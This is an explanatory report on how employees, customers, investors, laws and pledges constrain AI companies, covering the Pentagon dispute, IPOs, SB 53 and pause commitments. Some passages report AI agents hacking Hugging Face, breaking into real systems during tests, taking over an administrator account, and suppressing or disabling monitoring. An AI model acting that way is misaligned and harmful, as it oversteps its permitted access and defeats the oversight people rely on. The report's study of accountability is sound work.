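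OpenAI dropped that threat, but being fired can still be very expensive. Employees usually earn their shares over several years and lose any they haven't yet earned when they leave. At a private company, they can usually sell shares only when the company arranges a sale. Managers therefore still have a lot of power over their employees' wealth, even without a clause about criticism.

The revolt of November 2023 fits this explanation well. OpenAI was arranging for staff to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and Altman's removal put the sale in doubt. By supporting him, employees could also protect their savings. But those who gave money to the Guardrails Alliance in 2026 were supporting regulation that might make their shares less valuable.

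Some people have given up their shares to speak. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, gave up equity to leave, as Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*. Kokotajlo had been ready to do the same. These cases prove that shares do not silence everyone, but they reveal little about how many employees stay quiet to keep their shares, because nobody hears about those who do.

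A stock market listing could make employees more independent. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, and its staff should eventually be able to sell theirs without the company's help. Employees who have already sold have less to fear from being fired, but those who have not can now watch the share price every day, which may make them more reluctant to challenge the company.

### Have employees ever stopped a model?

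No AI company is known to have abandoned a model because its employees forced it to. Employees have protested against military contracts, but those disputes were about who would use a model. The closest cases involve delays. For example, fear of losing researchers may have been one reason OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer of 2026.

Coxon's resignation had a large effect outside the company. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, publicly agreed with Coxon and added that the company did not yet have a plan. Neither had revealed much hidden conduct, but they were insiders, and politicians listened. Members of Congress called for new rules within days, according to *'AI could kill all humans'* (Reuters, 2026) and *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday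 warnings* (Solender, 2026).

Twelve weeks later, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model acts as people intend). *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no specific incident or concern had prompted the decision. Amodei had already called for a slower pace in September. The company had good reason to reassure safety researchers who might otherwise follow Coxon, but there is no direct evidence that this is why it acted. Anthropic still planned to train the model, so the delay counts as partial change at most on the response scale.

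*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the largest collective statement by AI staff, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed it. It called for government involvement on the grounds that competition discourages each company from slowing down alone. It neither asked any company to stop nor threatened resignations. Some company leaders also signed, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, so employees were hardly defying their bosses by signing.

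Staff have had most success with decisions that did the company little harm. OpenAI could drop a contract clause or publish a statement about its politics without delaying any product, and the $25 million was Brockman's own money. A flagship model is worth far more, and most employees at an AI company were hired to build it. Losing the 700 people who threatened to leave in 2023 could have crippled OpenAI, but the company can replace three safety researchers.

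The employees who worry most about a model are the most likely to resign, usually one at a time. Each resignation can bring publicity, but it leaves fewer people at the company who might object to the next decision or notice that something has gone wrong.

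## Do customers and investors punish an exposed AI company?

A customer can delete an AI company's app and install a competitor's in seconds, whereas an employee who resigns may lose a lot of money in unvested shares. Many people already use several AI services. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of fairly tech-savvy people, the 170 active users who gave complete answers used an average of 2.83 each. Customers can therefore punish a company easily, but the punishment is hard to measure because someone who starts using Claude may keep using ChatGPT.

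### The Pentagon dispute

In early 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon led to a boycott of OpenAI. Anthropic supplied Claude to the American military under terms that ruled out "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute from a later court opinion. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February, he gave Anthropic's Dario Amodei three days to accept it, and Anthropic refused.

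Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract on 27 February, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk on 3 March, and the Pentagon then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon that same Friday. According to Newser's *Altman*, OpenAI accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes" but negotiated the right to build in technical safeguards and have some employees oversee classified projects from inside the Pentagon. Sam Altman had publicly supported Anthropic's limits, so some ChatGPT users accused OpenAI of opportunism.

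OpenAI announced the deal itself, so this was not exposure in the sense used here. But the boycott shows what customers can do when they are angry with one AI company and have an obvious alternative.

### How many people left ChatGPT?

American uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295 percent from Friday 27 February to Saturday 28 February, according to Sensor Tower, a firm that estimates how people use apps (Lee, 2026, *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*). A single day is a shaky baseline, but Lee also reports that uninstalls tripled in the four days from 28 February to 3 March compared with the previous 30 days.

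Lee does not give the number of uninstalls, which matters more than the percentage. Suppose that one in 1,000 users deletes ChatGPT on an ordinary day. Over four days, OpenAI would normally lose 4 users in 1,000, and at three times the usual rate it would lose 12. It would then have lost an extra 0.8 percent of its users to the boycott. The one in 1,000 is invented, but a drop of only 2 percent in ChatGPT's daily users in the United States from a week earlier also suggests a small loss.

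The boycott had a larger effect on Anthropic. American downloads of Claude rose 37 percent on the Friday and another 51 percent on the Saturday, doubling in two days. On 2 March, Americans downloaded Claude more often than ChatGPT for the first time. But Claude started from a much lower base, and Lee estimates that ChatGPT's mobile audience is 60 times the size of Claude's.

Some of the shift lasted into April. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked American adults three times which AI services they had used in the past week. The share who named Claude rose from 3.0 percent on 3–5 March to 4.4 percent on 13–15 March, and was 4.3 percent on 3–5 April, an increase of about 3.5 million people since the first survey. But only 50 to 90 people in each survey used Claude, and the upward trend was barely statistically significant. The first survey came after the dispute, so the surveys don't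 measure how many people used Claude before it.

Statcounter, which measures how often chatbots send people to other websites, has figures from before the dispute. Claude's share of these referrals was 0.92 percent in January, peaked at 3.6 percent in one week of March and was 2.66 percent in April, according to TechRadar's *New figures claim ChatGPT usage at 'all-time low'* (2026). Claude therefore still had about two thirds of its peak gain in April.

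ChatGPT was losing market share before anyone called for a boycott. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) tracks the seven leading chatbot apps. Between August 2025 and February 2026, ChatGPT's share of their daily American users fell from 57 to 42 percent, an average loss of 2.5 percentage points a month to ordinary competition. Google's Gemini rose from about 13 to 25 percent over the same period. Google's ability to put Gemini on every Android phone probably hurt OpenAI more than the boycott did.

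### What OpenAI changed

By Monday 2 March, OpenAI and the Pentagon had agreed to amend their contract. Mills reported that Altman had approached the Pentagon about the change, though neither side had formally signed the new language. The original contract had restricted only the use of "private information" about Americans. Critics worried that it would let the Pentagon buy location records or browsing histories from data brokers and analyse them with OpenAI's models. The amendment also covered "commercially acquired" personal information. Altman added that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency could not use OpenAI's services under the contract unless the two sides modified it again.

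This is partial change on the response scale, and it came remarkably fast. OpenAI probably gave up very little. It kept the contract, and the new wording bans only "deliberate" surveillance, which leaves its scope open to dispute. The Pentagon could hardly object to the clause, since it insisted that it had never wanted to spy on Americans.

OpenAI had to satisfy its employees as well as its customers. Altman admitted to employees in an internal post that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", and only later shared the post publicly. The company's leaders would have remembered that it almost lost nearly all its staff in 2023. Employees, customers and civil liberties groups all complained about the same clause that weekend, so we can't tell from the dates whose complaints mattered most.

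### Why July was different

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. This was far more serious than a badly drafted contract, but customers seem to have cared less about it. Nine days after the disclosure, Hess (2026) reported in *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* that ChatGPT had nearly a billion weekly users. The number comes from OpenAI's internal data, and ChatGPT might have grown faster without the incident, but there is no sign that users left in large numbers.

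Sales show a similar pattern. Anthropic had gained customers in March by standing up to the Pentagon, but Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that it struggled relative to OpenAI between July and September, the quarter that included the break-in. Its revenue rose 45 percent that quarter to $16.8 billion, which was slow by its standards. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic struggled because users disliked several new Claude models and OpenAI's Astra was impressive.

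The models had attacked Hugging Face, and ChatGPT's users had lost nothing. Research on other industries has found that companies often suffer little when they harm people who are not their customers. Angry users also had no clearly better company to switch to, since Anthropic soon admitted that its own models had got into real systems during tests. In February, by contrast, one company refused the Pentagon's terms and another accepted them, so anyone could take a side by changing apps.

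Business customers could do more damage than people with free accounts. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 11 percent in the third quarter, so losing 11 percent of its sales would eliminate its operating profit if its costs stayed the same. Many of those costs are fixed. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, notes that some of Anthropic's computing contracts require minimum payments whatever the demand, while customers can cut their usage fairly quickly. A scandal that frightened a few large companies could therefore hurt Anthropic badly, even if the public took no notice.

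### When the customer is a government

In 2026, the Pentagon tried harder than any other customer to punish an AI company, Anthropic, for keeping its limits. Anthropic's executives told a court that the company expected to lose more than $150 million a year in revenue from Defense Department contracts, and between half and all of its revenue from some defence contractors, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales*. They also warned of an "incalculable" effect on sales to customers outside government.

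In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers that the label did not affect the vast majority of them. That statement and Anthropic's claim of harm in court could both be true, but the company had reason to emphasise the harm there and play it down to customers.

Whatever the true cost, Anthropic could afford it. At its third-quarter sales rate, $150 million is about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. Anthropic said publicly that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position, and it took the Pentagon to court. A district court largely ruled in its favour in August, but on 25 September an appeals court upheld the label two to one. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court probably will.

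The United States had used the same kind of pressure on Taiwan and South Korea, but Anthropic relied on the Pentagon far less than those governments relied on American protection. Anthropic also had employees and customers who admired its refusal, so giving in would have hurt the company too.

### Who can overrule the founders?

Investors can discipline a company by voting against its managers, refusing it new money or selling their shares. At most of the leading AI developers, they cannot win such a vote.

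| Developer | Who has control | What other investors can do |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with a majority of the votes | Sell shares or cast a protest vote |
| Google DeepMind | Its parent, Alphabet, where two founders have about half the votes | Sell Alphabet shares or cast a protest vote |
| xAI | Its parent, SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls | Sell SpaceX shares |
| OpenAI | A board appointed by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation | Refuse to fund the company |
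| Anthropic | Its founders and a trust | Sell shares or cast a protest vote |

Founders often keep control through shares that carry extra votes. If a founder's shares have ten votes each and everyone else's have one, the founder needs only slightly more than 9 percent of the shares for a majority. The holders of the other shares, nearly 91 percent of the total, could all agree that a training run was reckless and still be outvoted.

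Anthropic's arrangement is more unusual. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven founders holds a single special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters. The share carries no right to profits, so its votes do not depend on how much of Anthropic the founders own. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the board. Anthropic's business partners mostly hold non-voting shares. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

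Founder control makes it harder for investors to push Anthropic either towards safety or away from it. Shareholders who thought the company should have signed the Pentagon's contract could not have replaced Amodei. Whether founder control makes a developer more careful therefore depends on the founders.

Even where no founder is in charge, shareholders have asked for little and usually lost. At Apple in 2024, a proposal for a report on the company's use of AI and its ethical guidelines won about 37 percent of the vote. It asked only for disclosure, a much milder request than asking a company to train a smaller model. If the same share of Anthropic's outside voters backed a proposal and the founders opposed it, the proposal would get less than 19 percent of the total vote.

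### What a stock listing adds

Two of the leading American developers went public in 2026. SpaceX listed in June at a value of $1.765 trillion (AllMind, *Anthropic IPO Preview*). Anthropic followed on 19 November and raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Its shares closed their first day 17 percent above the offer price (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). OpenAI, then worth $852 billion (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, 2026), filed confidentially for an IPO in June but said a listing "may be a while".

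Companies that sell shares to the American public must describe their business risks. Anthropic used 69,800 words to do so, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. It warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that its ability to measure whether its models behave as intended "may decline" as they get better at hiding their objectives. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, adds that Anthropic doubted whether the whole insurance industry could cover the damage from an AI catastrophe. The company also expected its dispute with the Pentagon to harm its reputation whoever won in court.

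The filing also described the break-ins during Anthropic's own tests, which involved four models. One used a password it had found to take over an administrator's account, changed settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own.

Outsiders learn more from these warnings than a private company would normally reveal, but the warnings also protect Anthropic. Investors who lose money can sue a company for hiding a risk, but their case is weaker if the company described that risk before they bought. A long list of dangers can therefore lower C, the cost of a later exposure. The list also gives Anthropic a reason to disclose incidents that have already happened, because a court may find it misleading to describe them only as possibilities.

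The filing is also mainly about harm to shareholders. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that it counts harm to other people only when that harm might cost Anthropic money. The filing mentions overreliance on AI once and doesn't mention the loss of human skills. Chakravorti wants Anthropic to publish a second statement about risks to the public, based partly on a register of AI harms that Chakravorti created. Investors can learn from the existing filing how a disaster might reduce their returns, but that is useful only if they think the disaster is likely enough to affect the share price.

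### What share prices can show

For mining companies, economists could estimate the cost of exposure by comparing share prices before and after hundreds of killings. This is much harder for AI developers. OpenAI has no daily share price, and Anthropic has had one only since November. Alphabet's price depends mostly on advertising, and SpaceX's also depends on rockets and satellites.

A simple calculation shows how many incidents a study would need. Suppose that a company's shares typically move 4 percent on an ordinary day for unrelated reasons, and that a safety scandal lowers them by 2 percent. If researchers average the price changes after n scandals, the chance error is about

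4 percent ÷ √n

It would take 16 scandals for the 2 percent effect to be twice as large as the chance error, and 256 if the effect were only half a percent. Few AI developers have had even 16 separate, serious scandals that surprised investors. Anthropic's shares may be noisier than this example, since their price ranged from about $95 to $115 on the first day of trading.

Single events can still be suggestive. In February 2023, Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day after its chatbot Bard gave a wrong answer about a telescope in an advertisement. The mistake hurt nobody, but investors seem to have feared that Google was falling behind Microsoft and OpenAI.

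Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter prompted a similar reaction. Mowshowitz reports that prediction markets, where people bet on the company's future value, marked it down by about 4 percent on the news, and thinks the drop would have been larger if bettors had not already expected the slowdown. *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list* (Dina, 2026) says Anthropic was valued at $965 billion in June, and 4 percent of that is nearly $40 billion. The settlement over pirated books, the most expensive result of any exposure so far, cost Anthropic $1.5 billion, or about 1 percent of the cash it had by October.

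### Do investors want restraint?

There is a reasonable argument that investors should punish an exposed AI company, because a catastrophe could destroy the company's whole value and no insurer would cover it. Most large investors also own shares in many other companies, which an AI disaster would damage as well. They might prefer every developer to slow down a little, even if the one they invested in earned less.

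Investors mostly didn't seem to punish exposed AI companies in 2026. SpaceX raised $75 billion while the NAACP was suing over xAI's turbines. Amazon, one of Anthropic's main backers, raised the value of its Anthropic shares by $50.5 billion between April and June, just after the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a security risk. These investors were presumably betting on future sales, which neither dispute threatened very much.

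Anthropic also has to use the computing that investors have paid for. Mowshowitz puts its commitments at roughly $800 billion. Spread over eight years, a period made up for illustration, that would be about $1.9 billion a week, so a six-week pause that left half the chips idle would waste almost $6 billion. Anthropic could avoid much of this waste by using the chips to serve customers or do safety research, but a longer pause would be harder to explain to shareholders.

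Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic's business depends on using its models to build better ones, and that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Anthropic also told investors that its models' abilities may advance faster than the safety measures for them. A shareholder who believes both statements has a financial reason to want faster training.

Public shareholders have not made restraint impossible. Anthropic delayed training its next model within weeks of going public. But Amodei and the other founders control the votes, and the company had $131 billion available, so the delay may show only that it could ignore impatient investors for six weeks. A developer that needed to raise money every few months would find it harder to delay training.

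Investors would probably become more cautious if an exposed practice directly threatened sales, for example if a court might order a model off the market or large customers might cancel. The investors would then be passing on pressure from the court or the customers, as they may have done when the mining companies lost contracts.

### Lenders, allies and app stores

Governments also depend on outsiders, including foreign lenders, allies that sell them weapons and trading partners. But sanctions can take years to organise, and a government can shift the losses onto its citizens. Iran agreed to suspend enrichment 14 months after the exiles' press conference about Natanz, while OpenAI agreed to change its Pentagon contract within three days of announcing it.

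An AI company's customers can switch to a rival every month, so the company has good reason to deal quickly with anything that annoys them, if it can do so cheaply. A government cannot lose its taxpayers that quickly, because most people cannot easily emigrate, and those who do may leave behind their jobs, families and homes.

Customers responded quickly, but that does not make them more powerful than a state's allies. The United States could keep up its threats until Taiwan closed its reactor. ChatGPT's users each decided for themselves, most stayed, and those who left had no way to agree on what OpenAI would have to do to get them back.

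## Which laws and pledges can an exposed AI company be held to?

A written rule can supply the clear demand that ChatGPT's angry users lacked. If a company has promised to run a certain test before releasing a model, anyone who learns that it skipped the test can hold it to the promise. California and the European Union have turned some of these promises into legal duties, and New York will follow in January 2027. None of these laws limits the size of a training run.

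### What a large training run triggers

California's SB 53, which also protects some whistleblowers, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. That total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). A 300-megawatt data center with 230,000 H100 chips would reach the threshold in about 13 days.

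Most of the duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. Every three months or so, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from models they use internally. All frontier developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

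SB 53 does not require a company to disclose that it has started a training run or how large the run is. An analyst who worked out from cooling towers that a run had passed 10²⁶ FLOP would have shown that the law's duties apply to the company, but not that it had broken any of them. The incident reports and internal risk summaries are exempt from California's public records law. Outsiders will see only an anonymised annual report on incidents, starting in 2027.

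New York's RAISE Act uses the same thresholds for compute and revenue. According to the law firm Davis Polk, companies get only 72 hours to report an incident, and large developers must file a statement with the state's Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model. The statement mainly covers ownership and contact details, but the department can demand more information. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that a new office within the department can write further rules, so the department might eventually ask about training runs.

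The threshold in the EU's AI Act is 10²⁵ FLOP, which the same data center would reach in about 30 hours. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing it, or of learning that it will. The company must also test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep a record of the compute it used, which the Commission can ask to see. Of the three laws, this one comes closest to making a company declare a training run. However, the act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, so it may not apply to a model that a company uses only internally.

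| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute that triggers duties | over 10²⁶ FLOP | over 10²⁶ FLOP | over 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Must the company report the run? | No | No, but it must register first | Yes, within two weeks |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
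| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general and financial regulator | European Commission |
| Start date | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026 |
| Largest run allowed | No limit | No limit | No limit |

A company that passes one of the compute thresholds has to do more paperwork, but it can still go on to train a model a thousand times larger.

The American fines are tiny for companies of this size. Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Both states had planned higher penalties. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, late amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum fine from $10 million, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York's maximums were originally $10 million and $30 million. The European fine could be about $2 billion for a company with Anthropic's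 sales. The Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model from the European market. Like an injunction against xAI's turbines, such an order would stop the company from benefiting from a continued violation.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

An early test of California's SB 53 came in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first coding model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. Fortune (2026) reported that the framework requires special safeguards for models with this rating, to prevent them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks AI companies' safety policies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing the model without these safeguards.

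The evidence came from OpenAI itself, and the Midas Project needed no leak because it could compare two public documents. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the group's account of the case, the introduction to OpenAI's safety report describes the company as "activating associated safeguards". But on page 29, OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

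OpenAI denied breaking the law. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" but said the extra safeguards applied only to models that combined High cyber abilities with long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to work for a long time without human help. OpenAI also said it had no robust way to measure that autonomy, which weakens its defence because it could not be sure the model lacked it. Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler both concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. The Midas Project added that if the wording was ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

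SB 53 makes an exception for false statements that were reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith, but not for failing to follow a framework. Honestly misreading its own framework therefore might not protect OpenAI in court, though a judge would first have to decide what the framework meant. OpenAI can also change the framework for the future, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

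Only California's attorney general can enforce these parts of SB 53. The office told Fortune that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state" but would not confirm or deny an investigation. No public action on the complaint has followed. OpenAI's answer counts as denial on the response scale, and there is no sign that it changed the model because of the complaint.

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets". The law lets a company choose its own safety plan and only requires the company to follow it and be honest about it. In September, the group made a similar accusation about OpenAI's Astra models. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports the group's claim that OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including one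 on loss of control, and had not done so.

### Why SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face was serious, but California said that OpenAI did not have to report it under SB 53, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law requires a developer to report losing control of a model if the model kills or injures someone. Otherwise, the harm usually has to meet the law's definition of catastrophic, which is dozens of casualties or over $1 billion in damage.

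One category of incident covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe, even if no harm results. It might cover OpenAI's later discovery that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The late amendments narrowed some of the other categories to incidents that actually cause harm.

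The attack increased support for stricter rules. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A stronger law would also bind OpenAI's competitors. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). He also signed a law that sets up a framework for independent assessments of AI risks (Manteca Bulletin, *Newsom signs McNerney’s bill to assess potential AI safety risks*).

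California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the attack. At the end of September, his office served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53.

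Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public when it said it tested its models in secure, closely watched environments. The suit therefore treats OpenAI's assurances as promises it can be punished for breaking. Bonta also says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI told Boone that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. It also said it has cooperated with the attorney general, though Bonta says it has stonewalled.

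The penalty is up to $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the total would be at most $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. But California courts have sometimes counted one violation for every person a company misled. With a million misled users, the maximum would be $2.5 billion for each defendant. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change how it operates, which could matter more than the penalty.

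In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Ziosi and twelve co-authors defend SB 53 as a first step that should produce evidence for later laws, and note that it has inspired similar rules in New York and Illinois. They also want California to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. OpenAI disclosed the 80 incidents only after an investigation, so the normal reporting system had evidently not been enough.

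### Promises to the White House

Before these laws existed, governments mostly relied on voluntary promises. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight commitments to the White House, such as letting outsiders test their models and protecting model weights, the parameter files needed to copy a model. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked how well the companies had kept them.

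The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched for the answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. One question was whether the company had a program to detect insider threats. The average score was 53 percent (52 percent in the full-length version of the paper). OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. Protecting model weights was the weakest area, with an average of 17 percent, or about 8 of a possible 48 points. Eleven of the 16 companies got no points for it.

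The scores measure how much outsiders could confirm, so a low score does not prove that a company broke its promise. A company got a zero on any question it had published nothing about, even though only one of the eight commitments was about publishing information. Companies have good reasons to keep quiet about their security, and some of the 16 hardly develop models of their own. On about half the questions, outsiders hoping to expose a company could not tell whether it had kept its promise.

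### Promises to pause

The most demanding promise a developer can make is to stop when its models become too dangerous. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own as their models approached certain danger thresholds. Some had made pausing depend on what their competitors did.

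The institute campaigns for strong action against AI risks, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several members of the panel that graded the companies share its concerns. But anyone can compare the old and new versions of a published policy, so this finding depends less on the panel's opinions than the grades do. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. That August, OpenAI decided to slow Astra under the "Critical" clause of its framework, so a weakened promise can evidently still have some effect.

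Anthropic had the strictest policy of the four. If a model reached a certain capability, the company had to put particular safeguards in place or pause. Anthropic dropped the promise to pause in February 2026. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", according to Gallagher. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had given in to this pressure. Still, if a test result can cost a company billions of dollars, its staff have a reason to interpret the result in the company's favor, and a softer promise might lead to more honest testing.

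But softer promises also give outsiders fewer violations to expose, and a company that can be sued for breaking its promises has a reason to promise less. Anthropic had publicly supported SB 53, but just before the law took effect, it published a separate, much less detailed framework to comply with it. The law therefore binds Anthropic to that framework, while its more detailed promises remain voluntary. Gallagher thinks other companies will do the same.

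Companies can also interpret a promise narrowly. In August 2025, xAI set a rule that it would not release a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on a test called MASK. A week later, it released a model that scored 71.9 percent, saying the rule did not apply because the model was for coding. Outsiders could easily see the breach because the limit was a number they could check, but no regulator could enforce the rule.

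SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for AI developers all leave companies to write most of their own safety rules. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, has argued that this is a strength because the technology changes too fast for lawmakers to set good technical standards. Gallagher would prefer a system like the one for American accounting, in which an independent board writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the board. Such a board could update its standards faster than a legislature could, and companies could not loosen them when a deadline approached.

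### When the US government stepped in

In June 2026, the US government forced a leading developer to take its best models off the market, which no state had tried before. Within days of Anthropic's public release of Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the model suspended under export controls, citing national security, according to the Future of Life Institute. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) dates the order to 12 June and reports that it covered Anthropic's two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July.

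This cost Anthropic far more than a fine under SB 53 could have. The company's revenue was about $127 million a day that spring. If the two models would have brought in a tenth of that, a share invented for illustration, losing them for 19 days would have cost about $240 million, 240 times the maximum fine for one violation. The real loss may have been smaller, because customers could still use Anthropic's older models.

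Export controls are a poor substitute for a rule that outsiders can check. Anthropic had announced its models openly, so the government was not responding to exposure, and there is no sign that the order limited training. OpenAI later restricted the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice, although the president's executive order that month had said it did not require a licence. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information on its testing framework. Without a published standard, companies cannot know which models the government will block, and watchdogs have no way to show that it should have blocked one.

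### What nuclear inspectors have to work with

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bars every member except the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China from having nuclear weapons. The others must declare their nuclear material and let the IAEA check that none of it is missing. For these checks, the agency assumes a country could make a first bomb with about 8 kilograms of plutonium, or with highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. If a country breaks its obligations, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council.

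The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not limit how much uranium a country may enrich for peaceful purposes, but the country has to declare all of it. If an analyst finds an enrichment plant with undeclared uranium inside, the country has broken its agreement, whatever it meant to do with the uranium. Most of Iran's breaches were of this kind. By contrast, an undeclared AI data center in the United States is usually legal.

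The EU's rule on notifying the Commission most closely resembles a nuclear declaration. The Commission can also demand documents and evaluate a model itself. But it does not track all the AI chips in Europe the way the IAEA tracks uranium, so a company that failed to declare a training run might escape notice.

### A treaty with a ceiling

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban AI training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to prevent companies from building AI much smarter than people until it is safe.

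The ceiling is very low by current standards. The 300-megawatt data center would reach it in about three hours, and xAI's Grok 4 used roughly 500 times as much compute. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because better algorithms let developers get more from the same compute. To limit those algorithmic gains, they would also restrict some AI research. Research would be harder to monitor than chips, and they suggest using interviews and whistleblowers to do it.

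The treaty's most useful provision for outside analysts would bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. At 40 percent of peak speed, that many chips would take about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring starts, and about five years to reach the 10²⁴ ceiling. Someone could therefore do a small forbidden run in secret, but a large one would take too long to be worth much.

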